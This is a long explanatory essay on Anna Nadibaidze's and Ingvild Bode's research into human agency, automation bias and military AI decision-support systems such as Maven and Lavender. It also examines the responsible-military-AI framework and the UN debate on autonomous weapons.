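# Anna Nadibaidze on human agency and human-machine interaction in AI-enabled warfare

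## From control over weapons to human agency

Anna Nadibaidze is a political scientist at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark. She studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence and how states try to govern that use. Much of her work concerns human agency, which here means, roughly, the capacity of people who work with an AI system to understand what it will do, make up their own minds and act accordingly. The older term, human control, comes from a debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. "Agency" suits the less dramatic worry that people may still take part in military decisions but lose much of their ability to judge.

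### Nadibaidze and her co-authors

In March 2021, Nadibaidze joined AutoNorms, a project funded by the European Research Council and led by Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the same university. The project examined how military AI changes international norms (shared ideas about what is appropriate) on the use of force. For her doctorate there, Nadibaidze studied Russia's development of weaponised AI. Her postdoctoral work is part of two further projects led by Bode: AutoPractices, which drew practical guidance from the AutoNorms findings, and HuMach, which is about "distributed agency", where a decision comes from people and machines together.

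In a 2025 interview with Marijan in *Q&A*, Nadibaidze recalled that she began her doctorate just as a UN report came out on the first use of fully autonomous weapons in an armed conflict, in Libya. By 2025 she had become more interested in how people intend to work with AI on military tasks than in how "killer robots" might replace them.

Nadibaidze and Bode publish together so often that it is easy to credit one with the other's views. Nadibaidze alone gave the answers in that interview and wrote a November 2024 essay for the law blog Opinio Juris, *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*. She wrote a long review of military software, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), with Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, and a 2025 journal article, *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, with Bode, Zhang and Tom Watts. She and Bode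 also prepared the AutoPractices Project's toolkit of good practices, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), with input from their team and 49 outside experts.

Bode alone wrote three of the texts: a policy brief of January 2025, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*; a policy note of May 2025, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*; and her remarks at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*. The January brief matters most here because Bode explains in it at length why "agency" is a better word than "control". Nadibaidze uses "agency" in her solo texts without arguing for it, but the change of terms is in the title of a 2025 preprint she wrote with Bode and Alexander Blanchard, *From Human Control to Human Agency*.

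### Autonomous weapons and the UN debate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition, but researchers commonly use this one, which is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Some existing loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before they strike, nearly meet it because they use AI to recognise targets, although an operator usually approves the attack.

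Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN for more than ten years, mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The group produced guiding principles in 2019, but states still disagree about whether to negotiate binding rules. In September 2024 they promised in the UN's Pact for the Future to "advance with urgency" on the matter. Two months later, Nadibaidze judged that the group had not made substantial progress recently. The talks have since become more specific. According to Bode, the group's 2026 working draft, or "rolling text", lists particular measures for putting human judgement and control into practice.

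Nadibaidze argues that the attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI. This is partly because of how autonomous weapons are defined. If the problem with these weapons is that no human intervenes, a system that leaves the final decision to a human looks unproblematic, so software that only advises commanders is not a formal topic of the UN talks.

There is good reason to think this leaves out a great deal. Targeting, the process of finding, checking, approving and striking targets, has many steps, and the weapon is involved only in the later ones. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. AI that changes how analysts sift intelligence may therefore alter an attack well before anyone picks a weapon. Nadibaidze's point is mainly about where the risks are.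 The narrow scope of the talks can still be defended as a matter of what diplomats can negotiate, since governments that have failed for a decade to settle the rules for one class of weapon would hardly settle them faster for military software in general.

### Decision support systems

The advisory software she studies is known as decision support systems. Militaries have had computerised versions for decades. A traditional system follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. It might, for example, use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. An AI decision support system instead relies on statistical patterns extracted from large amounts of data. This makes it more adaptable, but often makes it hard for users to see how it got from input to output.

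Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems into three types by their main function.

- **Description and analysis.** The software collects, organises and presents existing data. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017, began largely as a tool of this kind. It applied computer vision to drone video that analysts had previously gone through by hand, and which by 2019 came to more than four million hours.
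- **Prediction and extrapolation.** The software finds patterns in past data and estimates what is likely. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly took records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and gave people scores according to how closely their calls and travel resembled those of terrorist couriers. The scores could inform drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.
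- **Prescription.** The software recommends a course of action. A commander might, for instance, receive a proposal for which weapon to use against a target, based on live intelligence, the location, the weapon's effects and the civilian damage to be expected.

A single system can do several of these things. Maven started with video and now combines many kinds of data in an interface that highlights potential targets. Software that describes a situation without recommending anything can also do harm, because a commander who sees only what it has selected is relying on a choice that someone or something else has made. The review extends the point to logistics, where a decision about moving troops or equipment can affect later decisions about force.

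The three authors keep the usual name for these systems but distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software improves human decisions, which is what they want to examine.

### What "control" covers and what "agency" adds

In the early debate on AI in weapons, almost everyone spoke of human control, often "meaningful" human control. Bode recounts that the phrase at first referred chiefly to the last stage of targeting, when a weapon applies force. People described the human role at that stage in terms of a decision-making loop. An operator *in* the loop has to authorise the release of force, either by considering a particular target or by choosing from a list. An operator *on* the loop supervises a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself, and may have only a limited time to veto. *Off* the loop means that no human takes part in the process or oversees it.

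Bode uses the term "autonomous weapon" only for this last case. The boundary is less firm than this suggests, because a supervised weapon also selects and engages a target without human intervention if its operator doesn't veto the attack in time.

Decision support systems keep people in or on the loop by design, but these terms describe where a person sits in a process and very little about what that person is able to do there. An operator who approves targets from a list is in the loop whether they study each name for an hour or for a few seconds. Bode calls the second situation "nominal" control, in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them.

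"Agency" is meant to capture what "control" leaves out, and the two differ in two main ways. First, control suggests that a person commands and a machine obeys, whereas in Bode's account the influence runs both ways. People who use AI for analysis hand over some of the thinking as well as some of the labour, and the system's output then affects what they notice and consider. Second, discussions of control tended to focus on the operator at the end of the process, whereas agency also belongs to the people who choose the data, design the screen, test the system and decide whether to buy it. Researchers call the period from the first decision to build a system until its retirement the lifecycle.

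Someone who prefers the term "control" could argue that its meaning has already expanded enough to make a new word unnecessary. Bode acknowledges that researchers have proposed lifecycle models of human control, and "meaningful" could also be defined to include adequate time, information and training. The way Bode and the AutoPractices Project use the terms gives this argument some support. In places the project writes "human control/agency" as if the two were one norm, and in June 2026 Bode presented agency to the UN as a neglected dimension of human judgement and control, which is a more modest claim than that agency should replace control. The most defensible reading is that agency describes what has to be true of people before their control is real. Assessing agency therefore includes finding out whether a person who has control, in the sense of being able to stop the system, would also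 know when to stop it.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also proposes to retire the term "control", but for nearly the opposite reason. It describes meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator, and calls it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to meet that requirement. It recommends "meaningful human command" as a way to ease the tension. The AutoPractices Project maintains that military innovation and a strong human role are compatible, because people who exercise agency help operations reach their strategic goals within the law. That is plausible when mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to catch them, but harder to accept when an army wants a system because it acts faster than its operators can think.

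### The three-part definition

The AutoPractices toolkit defines the exercise of human agency as a capacity with three elements drawn from a literature review. The definition joins them with "and", so a person who lacks any one of them does not have agency in the full sense.

The first is the capacity to understand a system and to "reasonably foresee" what it will do, and with what effects, in the setting where people use it. The foresight need only be reasonable, since nobody can foresee everything. This capacity requires knowledge of both the system, including its capabilities and limits, and the situation in which it is used. According to the toolkit, an output can be technically correct and still be inappropriate in its context of use. An operator who knows the software thoroughly but the place poorly would be badly equipped to notice this.

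The second is the capacity "to deliberate and decide upon suitable actions in a timely manner". People need enough time to think, and they have to decide while the decision can still make a difference. An officer who merely accepts a recommendation has not met this condition, and neither has one who thinks carefully but objects only after the strike.

The third is the capacity "to act in a way that can impact the use of the system". A person may understand the system and conclude that it is wrong, but be unable to do anything about it because the interface has no override or because no one up the chain of command will listen.

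These elements can conflict, as in a scenario from the project's workshops. A navy is planning a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles to help operators identify targets. In one design, the vehicles select which data to send and which to put first on the operators' screens. This helps operators decide in time, but they rely on information the vehicles have filtered. In the other design, the vehicles send everything, which gives operators more to understand, but limited bandwidth may delay the information and leave them less time to use it. The definition doesn't settle which design is better or how much understanding or time is enough, so whoever applies it has to set the threshold.

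The toolkit also assumes that people exercise agency in good faith and in keeping with the principle of humanity that underlies the law of armed conflict. Without that assumption, a commander who understood a system perfectly and used it to deliberately kill civilians would satisfy all three elements. Strong agency protects against error and thoughtlessness much more than against malice.

Several participating experts said the toolkit's wording seems to refer to the moment of use. The authors intend it to apply to everyone across the lifecycle, and one collaborator warned that if people fail to exercise agency earlier, "at the use stage, it might be too late". Nadibaidze's own version, in the 2024 essay, is similar but also requires people to act on their decisions in a way that ensures responsibility and accountability. The toolkit instead presents accountability as one of the reasons agency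 matters.

The main reason of that kind is legal. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes duties on human beings, and Nadibaidze argues that compliance depends on being able to attribute conduct in war to them. Bode more cautiously describes a sufficient capacity for agency as a "possible condition" of compliance that has begun to emerge in the international debate. This caution seems right, because the requirement that a human answer for an attack doesn't establish how well that human must have understood the software behind it. The AutoPractices Project adds practical reasons. Large language models, for example, inevitably produce some false statements because of the way they work, and somebody must be able to catch them. People who come to depend on such systems may also lose the skill to do so.

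The definition may become harder to apply as the software changes. The toolkit bases its advice on the AI available when it was written, and presents some of that advice as likely to need revision for AI agents, which act without direct human guidance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes further, arguing that some agents built on language models are fundamentally unsuitable for the "kill chain", the military's name for the targeting cycle, because the system itself takes over initiative and interpretation. If so, the people nominally in charge would seem to retain little, if any, of the definition's second element.

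Nadibaidze's thesis does not depend on agents of that kind or on autonomous weapons. She argues that having a human involved in a targeting decision does not guarantee human judgement, and that the way people work with AI can deprive them of the chance to exercise judgement even when they formally make every decision. She therefore wants the international discussion of military AI to focus on practical ways to give analysts and operators the time and space to think about what a system will do in the situation they face.

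## How routine work with AI can weaken human judgement

Analysts who let software sort drone footage save hours at a screen but give up some of the decisions about what deserves a second look. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a loss of agency that can start with a sensible transfer of work like this. People's role can shrink without anyone intending it, through changes in what they see, how much time they have and what their superiors expect.

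### How a human check loses its value

Software that filters or ranks information often lets users choose only among the results. If a commander sees one recommendation or a short list, other courses of action become harder to consider. A list of targets also doesn't include the option of attacking none of them.

Speed makes this worse. Officers often describe military decisions with US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Armed forces want AI to shorten the loop so they can act before an opponent does. But people deliberate mostly in the orient and decide steps, and some of the time saved may come from that deliberation.

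People under this pressure are prone to several biases. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, operators may do this even when they know the output could be wrong, and are especially likely to do so when it matches what they already believe. Algorithmic aversion is the opposite tendency, to dismiss good output, for instance because it is unexpected. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey add an "action bias", which leads people to act when doing nothing would turn out better.

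A theory that people sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little could explain almost any mistake after the fact, so it is testable only if it predicts when each will occur. The review begins to predict this by suggesting that people are more likely to over-trust AI when they are rushed, when the situation is complex, or when the output agrees with what they already believe, and more likely to dismiss output that surprises them.

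Screen design matters too. Maven's interface puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. This is useful, but an officer could easily assume that a building without a blue box is a permitted target when nobody had entered it in the database. Officers also increasingly work with several linked systems, which some writers call "kill webs". If one program produces a list of names and another tracks the people on it, the user of the second program may never see why a name is there.

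Finally, people use all this software under orders. Targeting doctrine and rules of engagement (a military's instructions on when and against whom it may use force) determine who counts as a target and how much civilian harm commanders will accept. In the authors' view, militaries' choices about how to design and use these tools reflect what they already want to do, so the tools are not neutral.

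### Distributed agency

Under distributed agency, it is hard to separate what people contribute to a decision from what machines contribute. Many of these people never see a battlefield, including many of the thousands who helped label, catalogue and curate the data for Maven. By the time an officer looks at a yellow box marking a detection, labellers have decided which shapes count as a vehicle, and programmers have decided how the software uses those examples to detect one. The officer depends on these judgements but usually can't inspect them.

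The Skynet programme, which scored people in Pakistan by their phone records, shows how hard it can be to say where an error lies. It gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, and wrongly identified him as a member of al-Qaeda. His travel and calls resembled a courier's because he was meeting contacts and reporting from the same regions. Some critics called this a failure of the system and of the people using it. Others, including the National Security Agency, thought the algorithm had worked as designed. Both can be true, because the software found the pattern its designers wanted, but that pattern was a poor guide to who Zaidan was.

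For this reason, Nadibaidze rejects the contrast between a cold machine and a human, which she finds in a *Guardian* headline about Israel's targeting software, "The machine did it coldly". She instead shares the political scientist Charli Carpenter's worry that AI may make human decisions "too robotic". The same reasoning counts against a common defence of military AI, that software can correct human bias. Human assumptions enter the software through its data and design, so the scores it gives people may reproduce their own prejudices.

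If human and machine contributions are so hard to separate, it is unclear how anyone could establish that the human contribution has shrunk. The claim about erosion is easier to defend if it refers to something that can be measured without dividing the decision into shares, such as how often the person who approves a target notices that it is wrong. Legal responsibility raises a similar problem, but Nadibaidze and colleagues hold that humans remain answerable for an attack even when their contribution is hard to separate from the machine's. They worry that courts and commanders may then hold people responsible who had no real opportunity to judge.

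### How practice changes norms

Bode's AutoNorms project started from the idea that norms emerge and change through practice. On this view, armed forces can change what counts as an acceptable human role without any government proposing a new rule. Militaries have long used air defence systems with automated functions. In *Meaning-Less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts argued that repeated use of these systems had made a reduced role for the operator seem normal.

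The argument applies fairly naturally to decision support. A unit might shorten its checks in an emergency. If nothing visibly goes wrong, instructors begin to teach the shorter check and planners begin to assume it. An officer who later wants ten minutes to check a target looks slow, even if ten minutes used to be normal.

A repeated practice becomes a norm only if people also regard it as appropriate, and the evidence on that is mixed. US officials constantly stress that humans take the decisions. Frank Whitworth, as director of the agency that runs Maven, called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". This could mean that the old norm is intact, or that officials still use the same words while humans exercise less judgement, as Bode and Watts would predict. Settling this would require knowing what officers themselves consider an adequate check, and whether their answer has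 changed since the software arrived. Public criticism can also push norms towards stronger human judgement, as the reaction to reports from Gaza suggests.

### Maven, Ukraine and Gaza

Nadibaidze and colleagues support their argument with cases from three militaries. They warn that they could not independently verify the accounts, which they treat as signs of a trend.

The American case is the closest to a before-and-after comparison. A senior US targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The figures show a much faster pace but not whether he made more mistakes. Colleagues may have studied each target at length before it reached him, in which case 45 seconds could be enough.

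Maven's error rate is still a reason for concern. Bloomberg reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was 60 percent, and 30 percent in cloud or snow. But Whitworth has claimed that his agency's models match or exceed human performance. At least one US targeting official doesn't trust Maven blindly, and told Bloomberg that relying on it fully would be faster but would introduce errors.

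The Ukrainian figure comes from Vitaliy Goncharuk's *Survival of the Smartest?* (2024), a study of defence AI in Ukraine. Goncharuk wrote that in practice only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it, hardly enough for a balanced decision, so the human in the loop may become a "formality". The figure is weak evidence that decision support caused the haste, because targets that move or shoot back leave little time whatever software an army uses. Some of Ukraine's best-known programs may not even contain AI. Experts have described GIS Arta, which shares enemy positions with artillery units, as traditional software. Goncharuk also feared that a merely formal human role might make engagements more difficult, and someone could use the figure to argue for removing the human from the loop.

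The most serious allegations concern Gaza and come mainly from the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigations for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, which drew on interviews with Israeli military whistleblowers, official statements and Palestinian testimony. According to these reports, a system called Gospel marked buildings of interest. Another, Lavender, scored Gaza's inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A third, Where's Daddy, tracked whether people on the target list had entered their homes.

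Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's output for the first two weeks of the war and stopped when a sample showed 90 percent accuracy. After that, they reportedly treated the list like an order. Staff initially spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was male. If this is right, the content of the check was a worse problem than its length, because confirming that a target was male would not catch a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a militant.

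Israel's military denies this account. In a June 2024 statement, it described Gospel and Lavender as "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and insisted that human analysts always identify the targets. It has also said that operational and legal teams examine Gospel's suggestions. The two accounts may differ partly because one describes the official procedure and the other describes what people did under pressure. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected.

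Even if every detail of the reporting were correct, it would not isolate the effect of AI, because an army with the same orders and no AI would probably have killed many civilians too. The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. Its earlier doctrine reportedly allowed it to designate only senior military leaders as human targets, but after 7 October 2023 it reportedly included all suspected Hamas operatives and accepted far more civilian deaths per strike. It was also under intense pressure to retaliate for Hamas's attacks.

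Nadibaidze and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the destruction to people and machines working together within a particular strategy, rather than to the software's technical characteristics. This is sensible, but it makes the cases less useful as proof that working with AI weakens judgement. In Gaza, AI most plausibly increased the army's capacity to find targets. One Israeli colonel said that the army could for the first time assemble targets faster than it attacked them. Before that, the slow work of finding targets had limited the number of strikes, whatever the rules allowed.

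### Evidence from experiments

Experiments could separate the influence of software from that of orders and war. On automation bias, Nadibaidze and colleagues cite research from healthcare, transport and aviation, as well as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's study of national security decisions, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They use this research to show that the bias exists, but don't report how large it is. The size matters to their argument because a bias that leads officers to miss one additional error in a hundred would call for a different response from one that leads them to miss half.

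More recent work examines chatbots. Defense One (2026) reported on a January study from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, which found that people using large language models spent less and less time checking the results. Users relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that flattering chatbots gave users false confidence and kept them within their existing biases. This fits the prediction that people over-trust output that agrees with them.

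Neither result transfers directly to a targeting cell. Officers have training, procedures and colleagues who may object, but they also have less time and face stronger pressure to act. A better test would give trained personnel the same intelligence with and without AI recommendations, plant known errors in both, and vary the time available. If officers with the software missed more errors at the same pace, that would be good evidence that judgement erodes. If they missed more only when they had to hurry, the main cause would be the tempo that commanders set.

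### The false report about a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what followed. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used AI to help produce it, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN was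 unable to learn what the cargo was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The newspaper credits the analyst with discovering the error, but the CNN text says officials found it in the analyst's work.

The episode fits the argument about erosion well in one respect. Nobody delegated the decision to a machine, and people were involved at every step from the analyst's desk to the aircraft. Yet the officials seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI had contributed to the report, so those who acted on it earlier had no particular reason to question a chatbot's reading of the cargo. People also exercised judgement successfully, though very late. False intelligence has set off military operations without AI, so one near miss cannot show that chatbots make such errors more common.

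The anonymous sourcing is also a reason for some caution. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter attributes the intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination. IANS noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish that the failure occurred.

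The senators also asked about a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. A targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the campaign, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. It also cited CNN's sources, who said that US Central Command had used old intelligence that did not show the school. When Military Times published its report, it was still unclear whether a human had verified the target.

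Later reporting makes it harder to blame AI alone. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information with each other. Critics can reasonably say that an analyst's warning is easier to miss when forces prepare hundreds of strikes in a day. Supporters of military AI can answer that better-connected software might have shown the note to the right person.

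### The case for decision support

That answer is part of a broader case for using military AI that Nadibaidze and colleagues set out themselves. Modern militaries collect far more information than analysts can read, so without AI summaries, most of it may go unread. Ukrainian officials say that such systems helped their army liberate several cities. Herwin Meerveld and colleagues titled their 2023 article on the subject *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

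The humanitarian case for military AI also rests on its ability to process information. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said that faster and broader analysis may help people make decisions that comply with the law and reduce the risks to civilians. Militaries could use AI to warn civilians to leave a danger zone, or to estimate the effects of an attack on a power plant. Ukraine already uses Palantir's software to help plan the clearing of landmines. Critics of automation bias can overlook the danger of distrusting algorithms in these situations, where an officer who dismisses a correct warning about a school may kill the children inside.

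Some military lawyers also doubt that the checks will weaken. John Tramazzo suggests that people may trust AI less as they learn about its errors, and argues that commanders and their staffs "will (and must) always vet and validate targets", whoever or whatever nominates them. The "must" is easier to accept than the "will", because a duty to verify targets doesn't give staff the time to do it. If the accounts from Gaza are accurate, staff there had this duty and largely stopped performing it.

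Much of the evidence for the benefits is no stronger than the evidence for the harms. The humanitarian gains are mostly potential, and the claims of military success come from officials and companies who benefit from making them. Supporters and critics can also each explain the same numbers. Software that lets an officer process 80 targets an hour could instead let the officer review 30, spending two minutes on each as before but with better information. The outcome depends largely on how many targets commanders ask for.

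## The case for responsible military AI and the criticism of it

Governments have tried to influence how armed forces use decision support and other AI mostly through "responsible military AI", a framework of broad principles, nearly all of them voluntary. In 2023, the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both initiatives include commitments to international law, accountability, human oversight and proper training. By January 2024, 50 other states had endorsed the US declaration, according to Bode and Nadibaidze's *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. This essay, published in April 2024, is their main criticism of the framework.

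### The supporters' case

The principles can apply to any military use of AI, which is an advantage over the UN talks on autonomous weapons, since those leave out decision support. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), makes the supporters' case at length. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the first summit. The commission's members include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the study of automation bias that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite. Like Nadibaidze, the commissioners think the focus on autonomous weapons has been too narrow.

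States can also agree on principles while treaty talks stall. GC REAIM counts 58 states that endorsed the "Call to Action" at The Hague in 2023 and 63 that endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul a year later. China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action", according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A government that would refuse a ban may still agree to test its software and train its staff, especially if states acknowledge in the same document that AI could help protect civilians.

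The commissioners' central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it, instead of relying on rules for the operator at the end. This approach suits many problems with decision support. For example, a designer could make Maven's screen distinguish permitted targets from buildings that nobody has entered in the database, which would probably help more than telling operators again to be careful.

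### What states agreed at A Coruña

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026 and produced a non-binding document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026). The document states that decision support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" given factors such as the operational context, the system's technical characteristics, and its users' training and fatigue.

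The practical recommendations are more specific. Personnel should have a structured period to get to know a system before using it in operations. Testers should tie each system to the uses they have validated it for, which might have discouraged an army from relying on Maven to recognise tanks in snow. States should keep audit trails and report incidents. Such records could help settle disputes like the one over Israel's target checks, although the document doesn't ask states to publish them.

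Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed the document on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45. The 45 include the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel. Ukraine is the only endorser among the three states whose military targeting software Nadibaidze and colleagues examined most closely.

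Politics may explain the low number of signatories better than the text does. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that several attendees thought tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. But governments also kept the proposals each could carry out at home and dropped those that would have bound them or required new institutions. RSIS found that the document broadly reflects GC REAIM's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. It leaves out a binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent international dialogue and a central network of experts.

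### The "floating signifier"

Bode and Nadibaidze credit the framework with covering decision support as well as autonomous weapons, and problems that can arise at any stage of the lifecycle. They also think the subject deserves the kind of discussion REAIM offers, with many kinds of participants from around the world. But they object that "responsible" is a "floating signifier", a term that people interpret differently, often according to their interests. They recall that most participants at The Hague agreed that it was important to be responsible, but not on how to achieve this.

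Their essay includes a good example of the problem, although they use it to show how prominent the concept had become. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the department would pursue its Replicator initiative "while remaining steadfast" to its responsible and ethical approach. Replicator aimed to produce large numbers of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat. Someone who opposed the initiative could also have used the word "responsible" to explain why.

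The criticism is more specific about human-machine interaction. Studies have long found that people who work with complex automated systems often understand them poorly, lose track of the situation and perform badly when they have to intervene. A general commitment to human oversight doesn't specify which ways of working would help designers and commanders avoid these problems. Bode and Nadibaidze find that the framework leaves "appropriate" interaction undefined, and that international law is also unclear on it. This matters more if, as they argue, agency is distributed between people and machines, because a human's presence is then weak evidence of a good decision. They also doubt that the principles come with a concrete way to implement them.

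Their last concern is that vague principles help governments that prefer "soft law" (political commitments without legal force) to present a declaration or a set of guidelines as sufficient. Bode and Nadibaidze consider such guidelines insufficient for existing problems. Many states want a binding instrument instead.

Vagueness alone is a fairly weak objection. The law of armed conflict also relies on open terms, such as the ban on attacks that cause "excessive" civilian harm, and nobody has reduced that to a number. Bode and Nadibaidze admit that responsible AI is hard to define, even for civilian uses. Lawyers, courts and the writers of military manuals have spent decades arguing over what "excessive" means, and a commander can be prosecuted for getting it badly wrong. The important difference is that no comparable body decides whether an army has used AI responsibly.

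The United States and China refused to sign at A Coruña, though they had little to lose by signing if governments could interpret the words however they liked. Their refusal might suggest that the commitments had begun to restrict what they could do. But the US may have had another reason. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Washington voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. US diplomats objected that the second risked starting down a path to global governance. A government worried about that might reject even a text that requires very little of it.

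### What later work supplies

GC REAIM's report addresses much of the complaint that the framework has no path from principle to practice. It adds about seventeen pages of recommendations for the stages of the lifecycle and guidance for states and industry. The commissioners want national policies that identify points for intervention and set up training, testing, legal evaluation and compliance checks. The framework still has no way to make governments follow these recommendations.

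It is harder to say which interactions are appropriate. The commissioners accept that questions about human agency "cannot be answered in the abstract" and that someone has to translate principles into guidelines and standards. Their second guiding principle requires engineers to build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". On its own, without such standards, this principle could put the blame on an analyst who has 20 seconds for each name, which is the outcome Nadibaidze and colleagues fear. The third principle guards against this by requiring institutions to give people the training and design features they need for "informed human agency". Neither principle specifies how much training or time is enough.

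That language is close to Bode's, and the report cites her January 2025 policy brief. She belonged to the commission's Expert Advisory Group, but the commissioners take sole responsibility for the conclusions. Her participation suggests that she thought the framework was worth improving, but it doesn't show that she considers the criticism answered.

*Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), a journal article published eighteen months after the criticism, describes a "problematic gap" between the principles and the norms that govern actual operations. It proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation framework, a structured method for assessing what responsible use means in a particular operation. Herwin Meerveld, who had argued in 2023 that it can be irresponsible for militaries not to use AI, and Roy Lindelauf wrote a policy note for GC REAIM on this framework.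 People broadly in favour of military AI therefore see the same gap as Bode and Nadibaidze.

The article rejects a one-size-fits-all standard. If that is right, no international document could give a final list of the appropriate forms of interaction, and the 2024 criticism is partly a demand for something that general principles cannot provide. An assessment for each operation could supply more detail, but its value depends on who carries it out, because a force that wants to use a system has an interest in finding that its use is responsible. Bode and Nadibaidze face a similar difficulty in their own attempt at detail, the AutoPractices toolkit, which leaves its users to set the thresholds.

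The criticism is strongest when applied to the text that states endorsed. *Pathways to Action* lists the factors that make human involvement appropriate but does not explain how to weigh them. For example, a tired crew facing a fast missile attack has a strong reason to let the software do more, but their fatigue is also a reason to worry about how well they will check it. REAIM mentions interface design as one means of ensuring accountability, but mainly invites "industry and other relevant stakeholders" to address the design problems of human-machine interaction.

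### Voluntary principles and binding law

In the 2025 interview with Marijan, Nadibaidze called the chance of a new legally binding instrument "slim", unless a restricted group of states adopted one. She considered non-binding measures, including the responsible AI framework, more realistic in the short term. This is consistent with the previous year's essay, because she was predicting what states would accept, not judging whether it would be enough.

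The complaint about vagueness doesn't depend on legal form. A voluntary standard could require an army to plant errors in its software's output and measure how many its officers catch, while a treaty could demand "meaningful" control without defining it. Nadibaidze's prediction does weaken the case for dismissing voluntary measures altogether, because critics who make that case have to show that a better alternative is available. A treaty among willing states might leave out the armies with the most advanced targeting software. Nadibaidze mentioned the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a sign of how long negotiations through the General Assembly might take, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

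There is also some evidence against the fear that states will settle for soft law. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, name 42 states that in September 2025 declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations on an instrument for autonomous weapons. Their joint statement left open whether the instrument should be binding, so it doesn't prove that they all want a treaty. But 22 of them are also on Spain's list of endorsers, so endorsing voluntary principles evidently hasn't stopped these states from seeking something more. The United States, which Bode and Nadibaidze gave as their example of a government promoting soft law, has since declined to endorse the A Coruña document while continuing to oppose binding rules.

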